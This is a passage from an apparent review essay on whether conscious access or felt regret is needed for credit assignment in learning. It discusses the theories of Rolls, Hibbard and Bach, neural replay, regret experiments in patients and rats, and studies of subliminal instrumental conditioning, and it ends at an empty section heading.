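Rolls gives no numbers, so suppose Anna had a 95 per cent chance of leaving the key, Ben a 70 per cent chance of opening the gate if she did, and Carla a 90 per cent chance of getting the van through an open gate. The plan then had a 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60 chance of working and a 0.40 chance of failing. The chance that Anna left the key but Ben failed to open the gate was 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Given that the plan failed, the chance that Ben's step was the one that failed is therefore 0.285 / 0.40 ≈ 71 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for Anna's and 17 per cent for Carla's. If Anna hands the key straight to Carla next time, the chance of success rises to about 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86.

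One failure was enough here because the planner already knew something about each step. Rolls contrasts this with rules that animals and people learn slowly over many trials, such as "if yellow, a left choice is associated with reward". He points out that assigning credit is straightforward in a single-layer network, but a multilayer network needs hundreds of training trials and an explicit teaching signal. He therefore limits his claim to symbolic plans that have several steps and are used once.

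The theory requires a particular kind of processing rather than a global workspace. This processing needs a working memory that can rearrange its contents, and Rolls suggests that it may involve parts of the prefrontal cortex, especially an area on the left that is important for language. He objects that workspace theories never specify how widely information must spread before it becomes conscious. Driving a car involves much of the brain, yet people do it for short stretches while thinking about something else. Even speech may not be enough for consciousness. Rolls recalls that the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz used to ask him each morning how he was. When Rolls replied that he was fine, Weiskrantz objected that he had no right to say so because he hadn't reflected on it.

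The planner's assumption about Ben would still count as consciously accessed in the sense used here, because she can report it and reason about it. So if Rolls is right, some credit assignment depends on conscious access but not on broadcasting information to every module.

Rolls claims that higher-order thoughts evolved because they find and correct faulty steps in one-off plans. He separately claims that a system doing this would feel something. He supports the second claim by arguing that the alternative is hard to believe, and he acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial and may remain so. He also attributes the practical benefits to the computation rather than to the subjective experience, so his first claim could be true of a system that felt nothing.

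Rolls does not count a supervisory program that applies fixed rules as conscious. But he accepts that a computer correcting its own one-off plans would seem to be conscious if its symbols referred to the real world and it understood what the plans were for. Software agents built on language models now write plans and revise the steps that fail, so whether his account excludes them depends mainly on whether their symbols refer to the real world.

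### How much reflection does the correction need?

Rolls describes a much simpler kind of monitoring that he thinks may have little to do with consciousness. A small simulated network chooses between two options, and the neurons for the chosen option fire faster when the evidence clearly supports it. A second small network uses these firing rates as a measure of confidence and either keeps or abandons the choice.

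This raises a difficulty for his theory. If the brain stored a confidence level with each step of the moving plan, say 0.95, 0.7 and 0.9, it could identify Ben by picking the lowest, without any thought about a thought. Rolls could reply that this finds a weak link but doesn't repair it. To work out that Anna could give the key to Carla, the planner has to understand what the key was for and put the same people into new roles. Repairing the plan is therefore a better case for symbolic reasoning than finding the fault.

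Reflection can also find the wrong fault. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically separated, sometimes confidently explain an action with a story unrelated to what triggered it. Rolls suggests that people with intact brains may do the same when the action came from a system they cannot observe. A planner who acted from habit could then review a chain of reasons she never used and "correct" one of them.

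Finding the failed step doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. Rolls (2011), in *Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation*, describes patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who kept responding to a picture that no longer brought a reward, while saying that they shouldn't. They could report the mistake, but the system producing the response did not learn from it. Conscious access to an error is therefore not enough to assign credit, because the correction must also reach the system that made the error.

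### Hibbard's simulator

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin started with the delay between an action and its outcome, rather than with symbolic plans as Rolls does. In a conference poster, *Why Are We Conscious?*, Hibbard (2002) proposed that consciousness is a simulator with a memory, and that it exists to solve temporal credit assignment.

Hibbard describes a version of temporal-difference learning in which a stimulus starts a set of internal timers. Training shifts the prediction signal from when the reward arrives to when the stimulus appears, and the timers then cancel the signal when the reward is due. This works only if the delay between stimulus and reward is short and always about the same.

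Suppose a gardener overwaters her seedlings on Monday and finds them dead on Friday. No set of timers would span those four days, and any eligibility trace from Monday has long since decayed. But she can imagine the watering and, two seconds later, imagine the dead seedlings. If a trace halves every second, a quarter of it remains when she imagines the dead seedlings, so ordinary learning can connect the two. She can also repeat the imagined sequence many times.

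Hibbard argues that brains need a simulator to learn from outcomes that arrive after long and irregular delays, and that consciousness is that simulator. To support the second claim, he points out that conscious experience can detach from perception in dreaming, remembering and imagining, and that remembering an event activates the same cortical neurons as living through it. He also cites the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who argued that the brain constantly compares perceptions with predictions and directs conscious attention to mismatches. Conscious attention goes to unfamiliar behaviour but often not to behaviour that has been practised.

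These observations suggest that people tend to be conscious of situations they need to learn from, but they don't show that consciousness produces the learning. A chess program can explore thousands of lines of play, and we don't have to assume it is conscious of them.

The first part of the case is also weaker than it looks, because temporal-difference learning doesn't need timers if events along the way mark progress towards the outcome. If the seedlings turn yellow on Wednesday, yellow leaves can acquire a negative value, which later passes back to soggy soil. The harder problem is that a simulation has to contain the right events, so choosing what to simulate already requires a guess about what caused the outcome. The gardener also moved the pots on Monday and opened a window on Tuesday. If she imagines moving the pots and then finding the seedlings dead, she will learn the wrong lesson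 just as efficiently as the right one.

### Bach's conductor

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposes reducing the guessing by recording a change when making it, along with how to check it later. He compares the cortex to an orchestra that can play without a conductor, but less coherently. The conductor is an attention system that keeps an indexed record, or "protocol", of what it has attended to. In *Phenomenal Experience and the Perceptual Binding State*, Bach (2019) suggests that supporting learning may be one of this system's main roles.

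The attention system makes a local change to the brain's model of the world. It stores this change with the expected result, part of the current mental state as a memory of the situation, and the conditions under which it should be possible to check whether the change was right. When those conditions occur, the system recalls the earlier situation and either reinforces the change or undoes it.

For example, a forager decides on Monday that a brown mushroom by the river is the kind her aunt sells. She remembers the cap, the place and her guess, and expects to check the guess at her aunt's stall on Saturday. There she sees that her aunt's mushrooms have different gills. Because she remembers the guess, she can drop it without changing the hundreds of other decisions she has made since Monday, even though they are more recent. An eligibility trace can't do this, because it stores neither what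 the change was about nor what would count as a test of it.

The method works only if the forager expects a test and recognises it when it comes. If the same observation tested two of her guesses together, she couldn't tell from a bad result which one was wrong, as with the failed moving plan. Keeping such a record also doesn't obviously require awareness, since programmers use version-control software to store each change with a note about its purpose, and reverse it if a later test fails.

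Bach nonetheless defines several kinds of consciousness by this record. Phenomenal consciousness is the memory of a particular combination of perceptions and the relationships between them. Access consciousness is the memory of having accessed it. This is narrower than conscious access as defined here, because information can be available for reasoning before anyone remembers having used it. In another paper, excerpted in Closer To Truth's *Bach’s Cortical Conductor Theory*, Bach adds that the conductor can alter the rewards of other cortical structures. He believes people without a conductor would be "sleepwalkers" who could perceive and act in a coordinated way but couldn't reflect.

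That makes Bach's conductor a closer match to the credit claim than anything in Hibbard's poster, since it keeps the record and influences what other parts of the brain learn. But in a 2022 interview for Intel, he said that a person could be conscious without being able to learn, as long as working memory still updated. He gave the example of waking in a dimly lit room and trying one interpretation of the shapes after another, which requires remembering which ones have already failed.

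A more recent account from Bach's institute puts less emphasis on looking back. *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)* (Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, 2026) describes the conductor as a process that removes conflicts between mental representations. It also describes awareness of perceiving as simultaneous with perception, whereas the 2019 paper treats conscious experience as something the brain constructs afterwards. Resolving conflicts in the present could still help with learning, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of assigning credit after a delay.

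### Replay during rest

Something close to Hibbard's compressed rerun happens in brains. When a rat explores a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire when it is at particular places. During later rest, these cells can fire again in the same order or in reverse, much faster than they did in the maze. Researchers call this replay. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* notes that rodents replay places they have recently visited, places they might visit, and places associated with unusually large rewards.

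Replay can make up for a lack of repeated trials. In the moving plan, if all values start at 0 and the brain replays the failure once from the last step to the first, the value of Carla's step falls to −5. The value of Ben's step then moves halfway towards that, to −2.5, and Anna's moves halfway towards Ben's, to −1.25. Without replay, temporal-difference learning needed three real failures to change the value of Anna's step.

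After ten passes of replay, all three steps have values below −9.8. The brain has learned thoroughly that this sequence ends badly, but the values no longer indicate which step failed. This simple kind of replay can handle the delay, but it doesn't solve the problem that Rolls describes.

Human replay can reorder experience as well as repeat it. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, 21 people learned a rule for ordering items, then saw the items in a scrambled order. During the rest that followed, magnetic recordings showed their brains replaying the items in the order given by the rule, about 40 milliseconds apart. The sequences were detectable in the first minute. After the participants learned the items' value, the replay ran in reverse, the direction that would carry value back to earlier steps.

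Replay may also spread value to untried sequences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a study in which people learned six sequences that began with one of three items and ended with one of two. They then learned from two of the sequences which ending brought a reward. After a rest, they preferred the other sequences with that ending, although they had no recent experience of reward from them. The study's researchers concluded that replay had spread the value. But the paper shows that a model of ordinary memory, in which the context of a reward reactivates related items, develops the same preference after rest.

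The link between replay and later behaviour is mostly correlational. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people with more signs of replay during rest were better at changing their plans when rewards changed. Direct recordings from human neurons are rare. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* reports them from two people with implanted electrodes, who napped before and after playing a sequence-copying game. Most human studies infer replay from signals measured outside the skull, and *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* discusses how hard it can be to detect this way during rest.

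Resting volunteers might be daydreaming about the task, so these findings don't show that replay is unconscious. But its speed makes awareness of each step unlikely. At 40 milliseconds per item, a sequence of four takes less than 200 milliseconds, while brain responses to seen and unseen words in the attentional blink experiment took about 270 milliseconds to diverge. If each item needed its own ignition, the whole sequence would end before the first ignition happened.

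Hibbard could answer that replay is the simulator, and that dreaming already shows it operating. He would then need evidence that replay is conscious, beyond the fact that it simulates. If replay counts as conscious because it simulates, his claim that consciousness is a simulator is true by definition and makes no prediction about awareness.

### Do one-off plans escape the alternatives?

Experiments with delayed feedback come closer to everyday credit assignment. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) gave people choices between pairs of pictures. Choosing picture C over picture D brought no immediate reward, but it led to one after a later choice between E and F, whichever of those two they picked. A learner that credits the latest choice would develop a pointless preference for E or F. As the title indicates,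 people's responses varied. This would be expected if some people worked out the rule and others relied on recent rewards, but variation alone doesn't establish that explanation.

Learning from delayed outcomes can also be explained without assuming that people work out which choice was responsible. *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways* describes a task in which some choices had their consequences three trials later. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned normally from immediate feedback but poorly from delayed feedback. Models with balanced eligibility traces matched the healthy volunteers, and models with unbalanced traces matched the patients. The paper largely reproduces this difference with another model, in which two learning systems represent the situation differently. Neither kind of model includes a step for reflecting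 on past choices.

Both tasks repeat the same pictures many times, so they don't test Rolls's central case, in which someone corrects a new plan after a single failure. His theory is hardest to replace there because temporal-difference learning has no history to average, eligibility traces adjust the latest step most, and simple replay lowers the value of every step alike. A calculation can instead identify the faulty step by combining a memory of the steps with knowledge of how likely each was to fail. People can do this consciously, but the calculation itself doesn't require consciousness, and the reordered sequences in human replay show that resting brains can combine events using learned rules. A good test would give people a new plan to carry out once, let it fail, and check whether those who repair it correctly can always name the faulty step.

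Memory could also explain part of what these theories attribute to consciousness. Rolls notes that people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, are conscious even though they can't remember what they felt a few minutes ago. Someone with severe amnesia could reason about the moving plan in the morning and forget by evening that she had made it. Conscious access in the morning would not help her find the faulty step, because she would need a record that survived the delay, whether or not it stayed conscious in between.

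### Animals and infants

Rolls's theory implies that much animal behaviour could occur without felt experience. Animals can learn which stimuli predict reward, follow learned rules and form habits, all without correcting a symbolic plan. Rolls does not count the honey-bee's dance as flexible planning, because bees cannot combine its symbols arbitrarily, but he leaves open that some primates may have a system suited to such planning. The theory doesn't require speech, so it makes felt experience in babies depend on whether they can combine inner symbols before they talk. Rolls warns that theories of consciousness are still too incomplete to have practical implications, and this caution is important when a theory could lead people to conclude that an animal's pain is not felt.

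Replay could let a rat connect an early turn in a maze with a later reward without thinking about its own thoughts. This is compatible with Rolls's view, because he never claimed that all delayed learning needs reflection. Hibbard's view makes the same rat a candidate for consciousness because its brain simulates events that aren't happening. Bach told Intel that cats are conscious because they observe themselves as conscious and communicate this to people. However, a cat's behaviour towards people is weak evidence of what it observes about itself.

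For infants, Bach reverses the order that Rolls's theory suggests. *agi and consciousness joscha bach*, an online summary of one of his talks, reports his view that consciousness comes before a baby's model of the world and helps to build it. Safron and colleagues likewise describe consciousness, on this view, as an early-stage learning algorithm. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) argues the opposite, that the brain learns to be conscious through continuous unconscious learning. If so, much credit assignment must work before consciousness exists to help with it. Bach's account of the conductor has a similar problem. He says that this attention system must itself learn by the method it uses to train the rest of the brain. It can't have used a record of its own attention to learn how to keep one, so at least the first steps must depend on some simpler way of learning from outcomes.

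## Regret as a conscious learning signal

People who find the failed step in a plan often feel regret if the step was their own. In *What's the Use of Consciousness?* (2016), neuroscientist Chris Frith and philosopher Thomas Metzinger argue that this feeling changes behaviour in ways that unconscious processes could not. They use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. They accept that many activities need information to be available across the brain, but they see no reason why that availability should feel like anything.

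### What regret is supposed to add

Frith and Metzinger first argue that much skilled behaviour doesn't need the relevant conscious experience. In one experiment they cite, people walking on a treadmill correctly adjusted their pace for about six seconds before they reported noticing that the treadmill had begun to respond differently. In another, skilled typists slowed down after making errors but not after the experimenters inserted errors, although the typists' reports didn't distinguish between the two. The typing result counts against the view that assigning blame requires consciousness, because some process in the typists separated the errors they had caused from those they hadn't.

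Their case for regret has five steps:

1. Regret represents a past act as one's own, and as one of several acts that were open at the time.
2. To represent this, a brain has to keep what happened apart from what only could have happened.
3. Unconscious processes deal in probabilities. Only conscious experience presents one possibility as a fact that holds now.
4. The person experiences the damage as part of herself. She can't distance herself from it, so she has a powerful motive to avoid causing it again.
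5. The damage can include harm to her group, so the group's norms enter into what she learns.

Consciousness is supposed to play its role in the third and fourth steps. Suppose a forager eats some mushrooms that her group had agreed to save for a sick child. The meal is worth 4 to her and skipping it would have been worth 0, so she has nothing to regret if only her own interests count. If the harm to the group counts as −6 for her, the meal is worth −2 and the counterfactual regret is 2. Frith and Metzinger think that felt regret makes the −6 count, because the individual applies the group's punishment to herself.

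The third step is the most doubtful. A chess program keeps the real position apart from the positions it is exploring by storing them separately. Treating the most likely option as certain is also easy, and the attention-gated network described earlier does it when it picks an action. Frith and Metzinger could answer that their claim is only about how living brains do this. They would then need evidence that brains have no unconscious way of doing it, and the typists' results make that harder to believe.

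Presenting a possibility as a fact also distorts learning. Suppose the forager falls ill, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the mushroom caused it and a 30 per cent chance that the milk she drank at breakfast did. Leaving the mushroom would have spared her a loss of 10 if the mushroom was the cause, and nothing if the milk was. Her expected regret is 0.7 × 10 = 7, but if she experiences the mushroom's role as fact, she will learn as if it were 10. The account explains why regret motivates people strongly, but not why it would make them assign credit accurately. Frith and Metzinger themselves accept that regret may be a form of self-deception that benefits the group.

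### Disappointment, computed regret and felt regret

Psychologists define disappointment as a feeling that compares the actual outcome with a better one that the same choice could have produced, as when a coin lands the wrong way up. This makes it close to a negative reward prediction error. Regret compares the actual outcome with what a different choice would have produced.

| Situation | Reward prediction error | Counterfactual regret |
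|---|---|---|
| She expected 0 from eating it, got −10, and could have had 0 by leaving it | −10 | 10 |
| She ate it on a dare, expecting −10, and could have had 0 by leaving it | 0 | 10 |
| She expected 0 and got −10, but her only other food would have made her just as ill | −10 | 0 |

A program can compute the 10 in the first row in four steps. It stores the action taken and its payoff, here "eat" and −10. It looks up the payoff of each alternative, here only "leave it", at 0. It picks the highest of these and subtracts the payoff obtained, which gives 0 − (−10) = 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, it could then raise its preference for leaving such mushrooms by 1. Regret-minimising algorithms such as the sleeping experts rule build on such comparisons. Like the program that compares two boxes, this one need not feel anything. It also needs no representation of itself, because it can represent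 "could have chosen otherwise" as a list of options.

A false belief can make someone regret a choice that lost them nothing, whereas the loss in the unopened box was real but unfelt. If the milk was responsible, the counterfactual regret about the mushroom is 0, but the forager may feel terrible about eating it until somebody tells her about the milk.

### Gambles that reveal the other outcome

Regret requires knowing what the rejected option would have brought, so the standard experiment reveals this on some trials and withholds it on others. Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, showed people two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two possible results, drawn from +200, +50, −50 and −200 French francs, and the size of each sector showed its probability. After choosing a wheel, people saw either its result alone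 or the results of both wheels, then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

The 18 healthy volunteers felt very bad about losing 50 when the other wheel would have won them 200, but roughly neutral about the same loss when the other wheel would have lost them 200. Even winning 50 made them unhappy if the other wheel would have won them 200. Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result made no difference to their feelings. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded much as the healthy volunteers did.

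On average, the healthy volunteers gained about 367 francs and the orbitofrontal patients lost 110. Most of the volunteers' gain, 297 francs, came from trials that revealed both wheels' results. Camille and colleagues concluded that people learn from regret and make choices to avoid it. But seeing both results also provides twice as much information, which was valuable because the researchers had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often. A learner without feelings could also have used the second result to choose better. The patients did no better when they saw both results, so they lacked either the feeling or the ability to use the information, and the experiment can't show which.

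In *Regret and its avoidance*, Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of 15 volunteers during 192 similar trials. On half of them the computer chose the wheel, which removed the volunteer's responsibility. The ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward prediction errors, distinguished wins from losses only when the volunteers had chosen for themselves. On those trials, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus were more active the more the other wheel's result exceeded the volunteer's own. The size of a disappointment correlated with activity in different areas.

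The volunteers also made more regret-avoiding choices as the session went on. Coricelli and colleagues measured the regret that a wheel could cause as the gap between its worst result and the other wheel's best. If one wheel offers +50 or −50 and the other +200 or −50, the gap is 250 for the first and 100 for the second. In their fitted model, that difference of 150 halves the odds of choosing the first wheel, other things being equal. Just before a choice, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, which is important for emotion, increased with the regret that the person had accumulated so far. The researchers take this to mean that the brain anticipates regret using the same circuits that produce it.

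In the scanner, "regret" meant the difference between two payoffs. The volunteers rated their feelings only in a practice session beforehand, so the brain activity tracks this counterfactual regret at least as directly as it tracks felt regret. It is also unclear whether the volunteers were correcting mistakes. Experience changed the risks they were willing to take, but the wheels displayed their true odds, so anyone who trusted those odds had little to learn from the results, and avoiding regret sometimes meant giving up expected value.

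Later imaging studies broadly support the locations. *I could have done otherwise*, which pools 20 brain-imaging studies, identifies the orbitofrontal cortex as a hub in a network that also includes the anterior cingulate cortex, hippocampus, striatum and amygdala. It covers both alternatives that people deliberately imagine and unchosen outcomes that the brain evaluates during a task, but only the first clearly involves conscious thought. Varma, Chowdhury and Yu's meta-analysis, *The road not taken*, notes that results differ considerably between studies.

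### When feeling and choice come apart

*What might have been?* (Levens, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) made the evidence from brain damage harder to interpret. It compared seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline, and six with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, further out to the side. Five patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 26 healthy people served as comparisons. Everyone made 84 choices between gambles, saw the results of both gambles each time, and rated their feelings.

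| Group | Sensitivity of feelings to regret | Choices of the clearly better gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | normal | 77% |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | no significant difference from healthy | 64% |
| Ventromedial damage | no significant difference from healthy | 48% |
| Lateral orbitofrontal damage | reduced | 66% |

The "clearly better" gamble had a higher expected payoff and a lower risk. Only the ventromedial group chose it significantly less often than the healthy group, although their regret seemed normal. The lateral group felt less regret, and their ratings responded to the unchosen gamble only about a third as strongly as healthy people's did, but their choices were close to those of patients with damage elsewhere.

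Levens and colleagues suggest that the damage in the 2004 patients may have extended into the lateral region, which would explain why those patients lacked regret and also chose badly. The groups were small, the lateral patients had damage mainly on one side of the brain, and the direct comparison of regret between the two patient groups fell just short of significance. The researchers also warn that they designed the task to study emotion, not learning. Because people could see the odds, they could choose well without remembering any earlier result. The results from the lateral patients therefore show that people can make good choices with less regret, but not that they can learn with less regret.

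People without brain lesions can also feel regret without making better choices. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* found that people with psychopathic traits felt regret after bad outcomes but did not use expected regret to guide their choices. Those who took expected regret into account less had been in prison more often. If feeling regret helps people learn, some further process must turn the feeling into a change in behaviour.

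*Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, a review, found only four studies of how brain lesions affect thinking about what might have been. Patients with prefrontal damage who rarely think about alternatives of their own accord do as well as other people once specific questions guide them, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies. A defender of felt regret might propose that the feeling normally prompts people to compare what happened with the alternatives, though it could equally result from a comparison that has already begun.

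### Rats that look back

Rats can't report their feelings, but researchers can design tasks in which rats make a mistake and discover it. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats in a maze. When a rat reached a feeder and found no food, the activity representing reward there fell, and the neurons then represented the place where the rat would have found food.

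The same researchers later built a circular track, called Restaurant Row, with four feeders that gave banana, cherry, chocolate or plain pellets. As a rat approached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait, from 1 second up to 30 or 45. The rat had an hour a day to earn all its food, so waiting at one feeder left less time for the others. Each of the four rats had its own limit for each flavour, and usually waited if the delay was below that limit and moved on if it was above.

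Sometimes a rat skipped a good offer and met a bad one at the next feeder. The researchers compared these cases with two controls: sequences in which the rat had accepted the good offer before meeting the bad one, and sequences with two bad offers in a row. Both controls should produce disappointment without regret. The rats tended to stop and look back towards the previous feeder only when they had skipped a good offer. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum then represented arriving at that feeder, where the rat had made its choice, more strongly than they represented the food it had missed. The rats also became more willing to wait out the bad offer, and they spent about 15 seconds on the food instead of the usual 25.

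Hunger might explain part of these results. A rat that had accepted the good offer had just eaten, so it had less reason to wait for the next pellet. In the other comparison, where the rat had not eaten at the previous feeder, the difference in waiting was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The looking back and the neural activity are harder to explain by hunger, and they are good evidence that rats represent a rejected option after a mistake. Counterfactual regret requires such a representation, but a rat could have it without feeling regret.

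A human version of the task gave a different result. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people who had skipped a good offer became less rather than more willing to accept a bad one. Differences between the species or the tasks may explain this. Either way, waiting longer for a bad offer is a poor sign of learning, since accepting it doesn't recover the good one. *Mice learn to avoid regret* distinguishes the immediate effects of a regretful episode from learning to avoid such episodes in future, and concludes that mice do learn to avoid them.

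The rat findings also pose a problem for Frith and Metzinger, who consider social content essential to regret. A rat that skips a banana pellet has broken no group norm. If it still feels regret, regret doesn't depend on social content. If it doesn't, an animal can compare its choice with a better one, and change what it does next, without feeling regret.

### Does the feeling do the teaching?

One objection to treating felt regret as a learning signal is that the feeling may reflect an update that has already happened. Dopamine signals and eligibility traces act within seconds, but people can regret a decision for years.

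Frith and Metzinger similarly accept that the experience of choosing an action seems to come too late to cause the choice, but they argue that experience can still affect the next choice. They propose that brains predict regret much as they predict reward, and steer away from choices likely to bring it. Coricelli's volunteers increasingly avoided regret, which fits this proposal. However, the models in both gambling experiments calculate anticipated regret from the payoffs on the wheels, so they would fit equally well if people anticipated the payoffs and felt nothing until later. A better test would be whether a person's rating of regret on one trial predicts their next choice after controlling for the payoffs.

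People can also learn the wrong lesson from felt regret. *Once bitten, twice shy* describes a card game in which the best strategy was to stop after five cards. Most people stopped after about six, but those who had recently experienced regret turned over more, and 56 per cent of them lost by reaching the eighth card. The study found that regret leads people to reject whatever decision came before the bad outcome, even if it was likely to succeed, and that this effect carried over from one task to another. A program that computed counterfactual regret could also reject a good decision if it learned too much from a single result, but it would have no reason to carry a loss from one game into a different one.

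People also don't seem to need the pain of regret to make them look for information about options they rejected. The journalist Eric Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been* that people seek out the results of those options even when knowing hurts. The study he describes attributes this to the brain's reward system, which treats satisfying curiosity as rewarding in itself. On this account, people would tolerate regret to get the information.

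A defender can answer that gambling for money is the wrong test because the payoffs already have set values. In the mushroom example, something has to make the harm to the child count against the meal before anyone can calculate regret, and Frith and Metzinger say that identifying with the group does this. A designer could give a program a fixed weight for harm to others, so calculating regret still requires no feeling. Frith and Metzinger's argument depends on whether an animal with selfish urges could acquire and keep such a weight without suffering when it hurts the group. The experiments with wheels and feeders don't test this, because no subject's choice affected anyone else.

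Regret may matter more for mending relations than for improving decisions. Frith and Metzinger describe experiments in which cooperation broke down when some people took from the group without contributing, and recovered when the others could punish them. People punished those who seemed to have acted freely, but not those who were following the experimenter's instructions. Someone who shows regret accepts responsibility and gives the group less reason to punish. Regret could serve both functions, since a person who apologises for taking something may also leave it alone next time. But if regret evolved to win forgiveness, it would only need to follow what the group blames, which can differ from what caused the harm. Among the Mopan Maya of Central America, for instance, punishment depends on the damage done, and "I didn't mean it" is no defence.

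### Who receives the blame?

On Frith and Metzinger's account, felt regret applies to the person as a whole. Its content is "I did this and could have done otherwise", and it depends on representing oneself as the same individual then and now. A forager who regrets eating the mushroom knows which choice to blame and who made it, but the feeling isn't directed at smell, sight or habit, and it doesn't divide the 10 among the modules that proposed eating. Structural credit assignment would still need a local rule, such as the ones the Conscious Turing Machine's modules apply to themselves.

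The brain evidence also suggests that credit is assigned to choices. Levens and colleagues cite a study in which monkeys with lateral orbitofrontal damage had trouble assigning a reward to the choice that had produced it. In the rats, neurons represented the place where the animals had made the decision. Neither result shows a signal going to the particular processes that had favoured the choice.

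People sometimes regret something more specific. The forager might think "I should have looked at the cap instead of trusting the smell", which singles out one module and gives her something to do differently next time. This is the best case for the idea that felt regret assigns credit within a mind, but it works only if she knows which process drove her choice. Frith and Metzinger cite experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers misled people about what they had chosen, and the people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A forager who had acted from habit could likewise sincerely regret trusting her nose, just as the planner corrects a reason she never used.

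## Can people learn which unseen cue pays?

To test whether credit assignment requires conscious access, researchers can hide part of the information a learner needs and see whether the person still learns. The best-known experiments hide the cue during instrumental conditioning, which is learning to act, or to hold back, because of the outcomes that follow.

### A gamble on a hidden symbol

In the standard task, a symbol flashes between two masks, patterned images that stop the viewer from seeing it. The person then chooses between a risky response and a safe one. The risky response always wins money after one symbol and always loses money after another. The person then sees the result. To do better than chance, the person's brain has to tell the symbols apart and connect each one with the results that followed it.

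If people learn to take the risk more often on the winning symbol without seeing it, they will have assigned credit to the right cue without being able to report it or reason about it. This would refute the claim that such learning requires conscious access to the cue, but not the weaker claim that access helps. A failure to learn would be consistent with the stronger claim but wouldn't prove it, because the masks may have weakened the symbol too much for any process, conscious or unconscious, to use.

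### Learning without seeing

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported the first positive result in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. They showed participants unfamiliar symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, choosing the duration for each person beforehand. Each of three sessions had 120 trials and three new symbols, one winning £1, one losing £1 and one neutral. Half the participants made the risky response by pressing a button and the other half by holding back, so a general urge to press could not explain the result.

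To check that the symbols were invisible, the researchers showed people two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they looked different. People answered correctly 48 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Their average d′, which compares how often people say "different" when the symbols differ and when they match, was 0.08. A person who can't tell the symbols apart has a d′ of 0, and one who says "different" to 69 per cent of differing pairs and 31 per cent of matching pairs has a d′ of about 1. The researchers dropped two people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts, which left 20.

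These 20 people won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won them nothing on average. By the end, they responded correctly about 63 per cent of the time, a level they had reached halfway through. When the researchers showed them the symbols unmasked afterwards, they preferred the winning ones to the losing ones but didn't recognise any of them.

Pessiglione and colleagues modelled the choices with a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each symbol has a value Q, which starts at 0.1 and changes only after a risky response:

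new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (result − old Q)

chance of taking the risk = 1/(1 + e^(−Q/0.9))

The result is +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers chose the 0.1 and 0.9 in these formulas to fit people's choices. The model starts with a 53 per cent chance of taking the risk. One win raises Q to 0.19 and the chance to 55 per cent, and ten wins raise Q to 0.69 and the chance to 68 per cent. Even with a perfectly learned value of 1, the chance is only 75 per cent, so the model describes a slow and hesitant learner that never represents a rule such as "this symbol wins".

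Brain scans fitted the model. Activity in the ventral striatum followed a symbol's current value when the symbol appeared, and the reward prediction error when the result appeared. Part of the visual cortex also came to respond differently to winning and losing symbols, especially in people who won more. The researchers did not find where the brain turned these values into responses. They accepted that awareness would have helped, writing that people would have learned the task in a trial or two if the symbols had been visible.

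### Attention without awareness

*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) used arrows instead of symbols. An arrow pointing left or right appeared for 10 milliseconds above or below the centre of the screen. After a further 30 milliseconds, a mask appeared with a cut-out that fitted the arrow's outline. One direction meant that a gamble would win, and the other that it would lose. People who declined the gamble still found out whether they would have won or lost.

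By the end of the first experiment, the 21 participants accepted the gamble on about 65 per cent of winning arrows and 40 per cent of losing ones. They earned €7.24 on average, whereas guessing would have earned them €6. Thirteen of the 21 showed learning when tested individually. In the second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew attention away from it. The 22 participants earned exactly €6, and only two did better than chance.

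Mastropasqua and Turatto concluded that this kind of learning needs attention but not awareness. Their result doesn't clearly support attention-gated learning, because in that theory the feedback that guides learning comes from the chosen action, whereas the oval moved attention before the arrow appeared.

The result has two other possible explanations. Diverting attention might have made the mask more effective, leaving no signal to learn from. Mastropasqua and Turatto think this unlikely, because attention affects this kind of masking mainly when the mask follows the target by more than 80 milliseconds, but they don't rule it out. Alternatively, learning in the first experiment may have depended on brief conscious glimpses of the arrow, which the oval then prevented. In that case, the experiments would not separate the effects of attention from those of awareness.

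### Attempts to repeat the result

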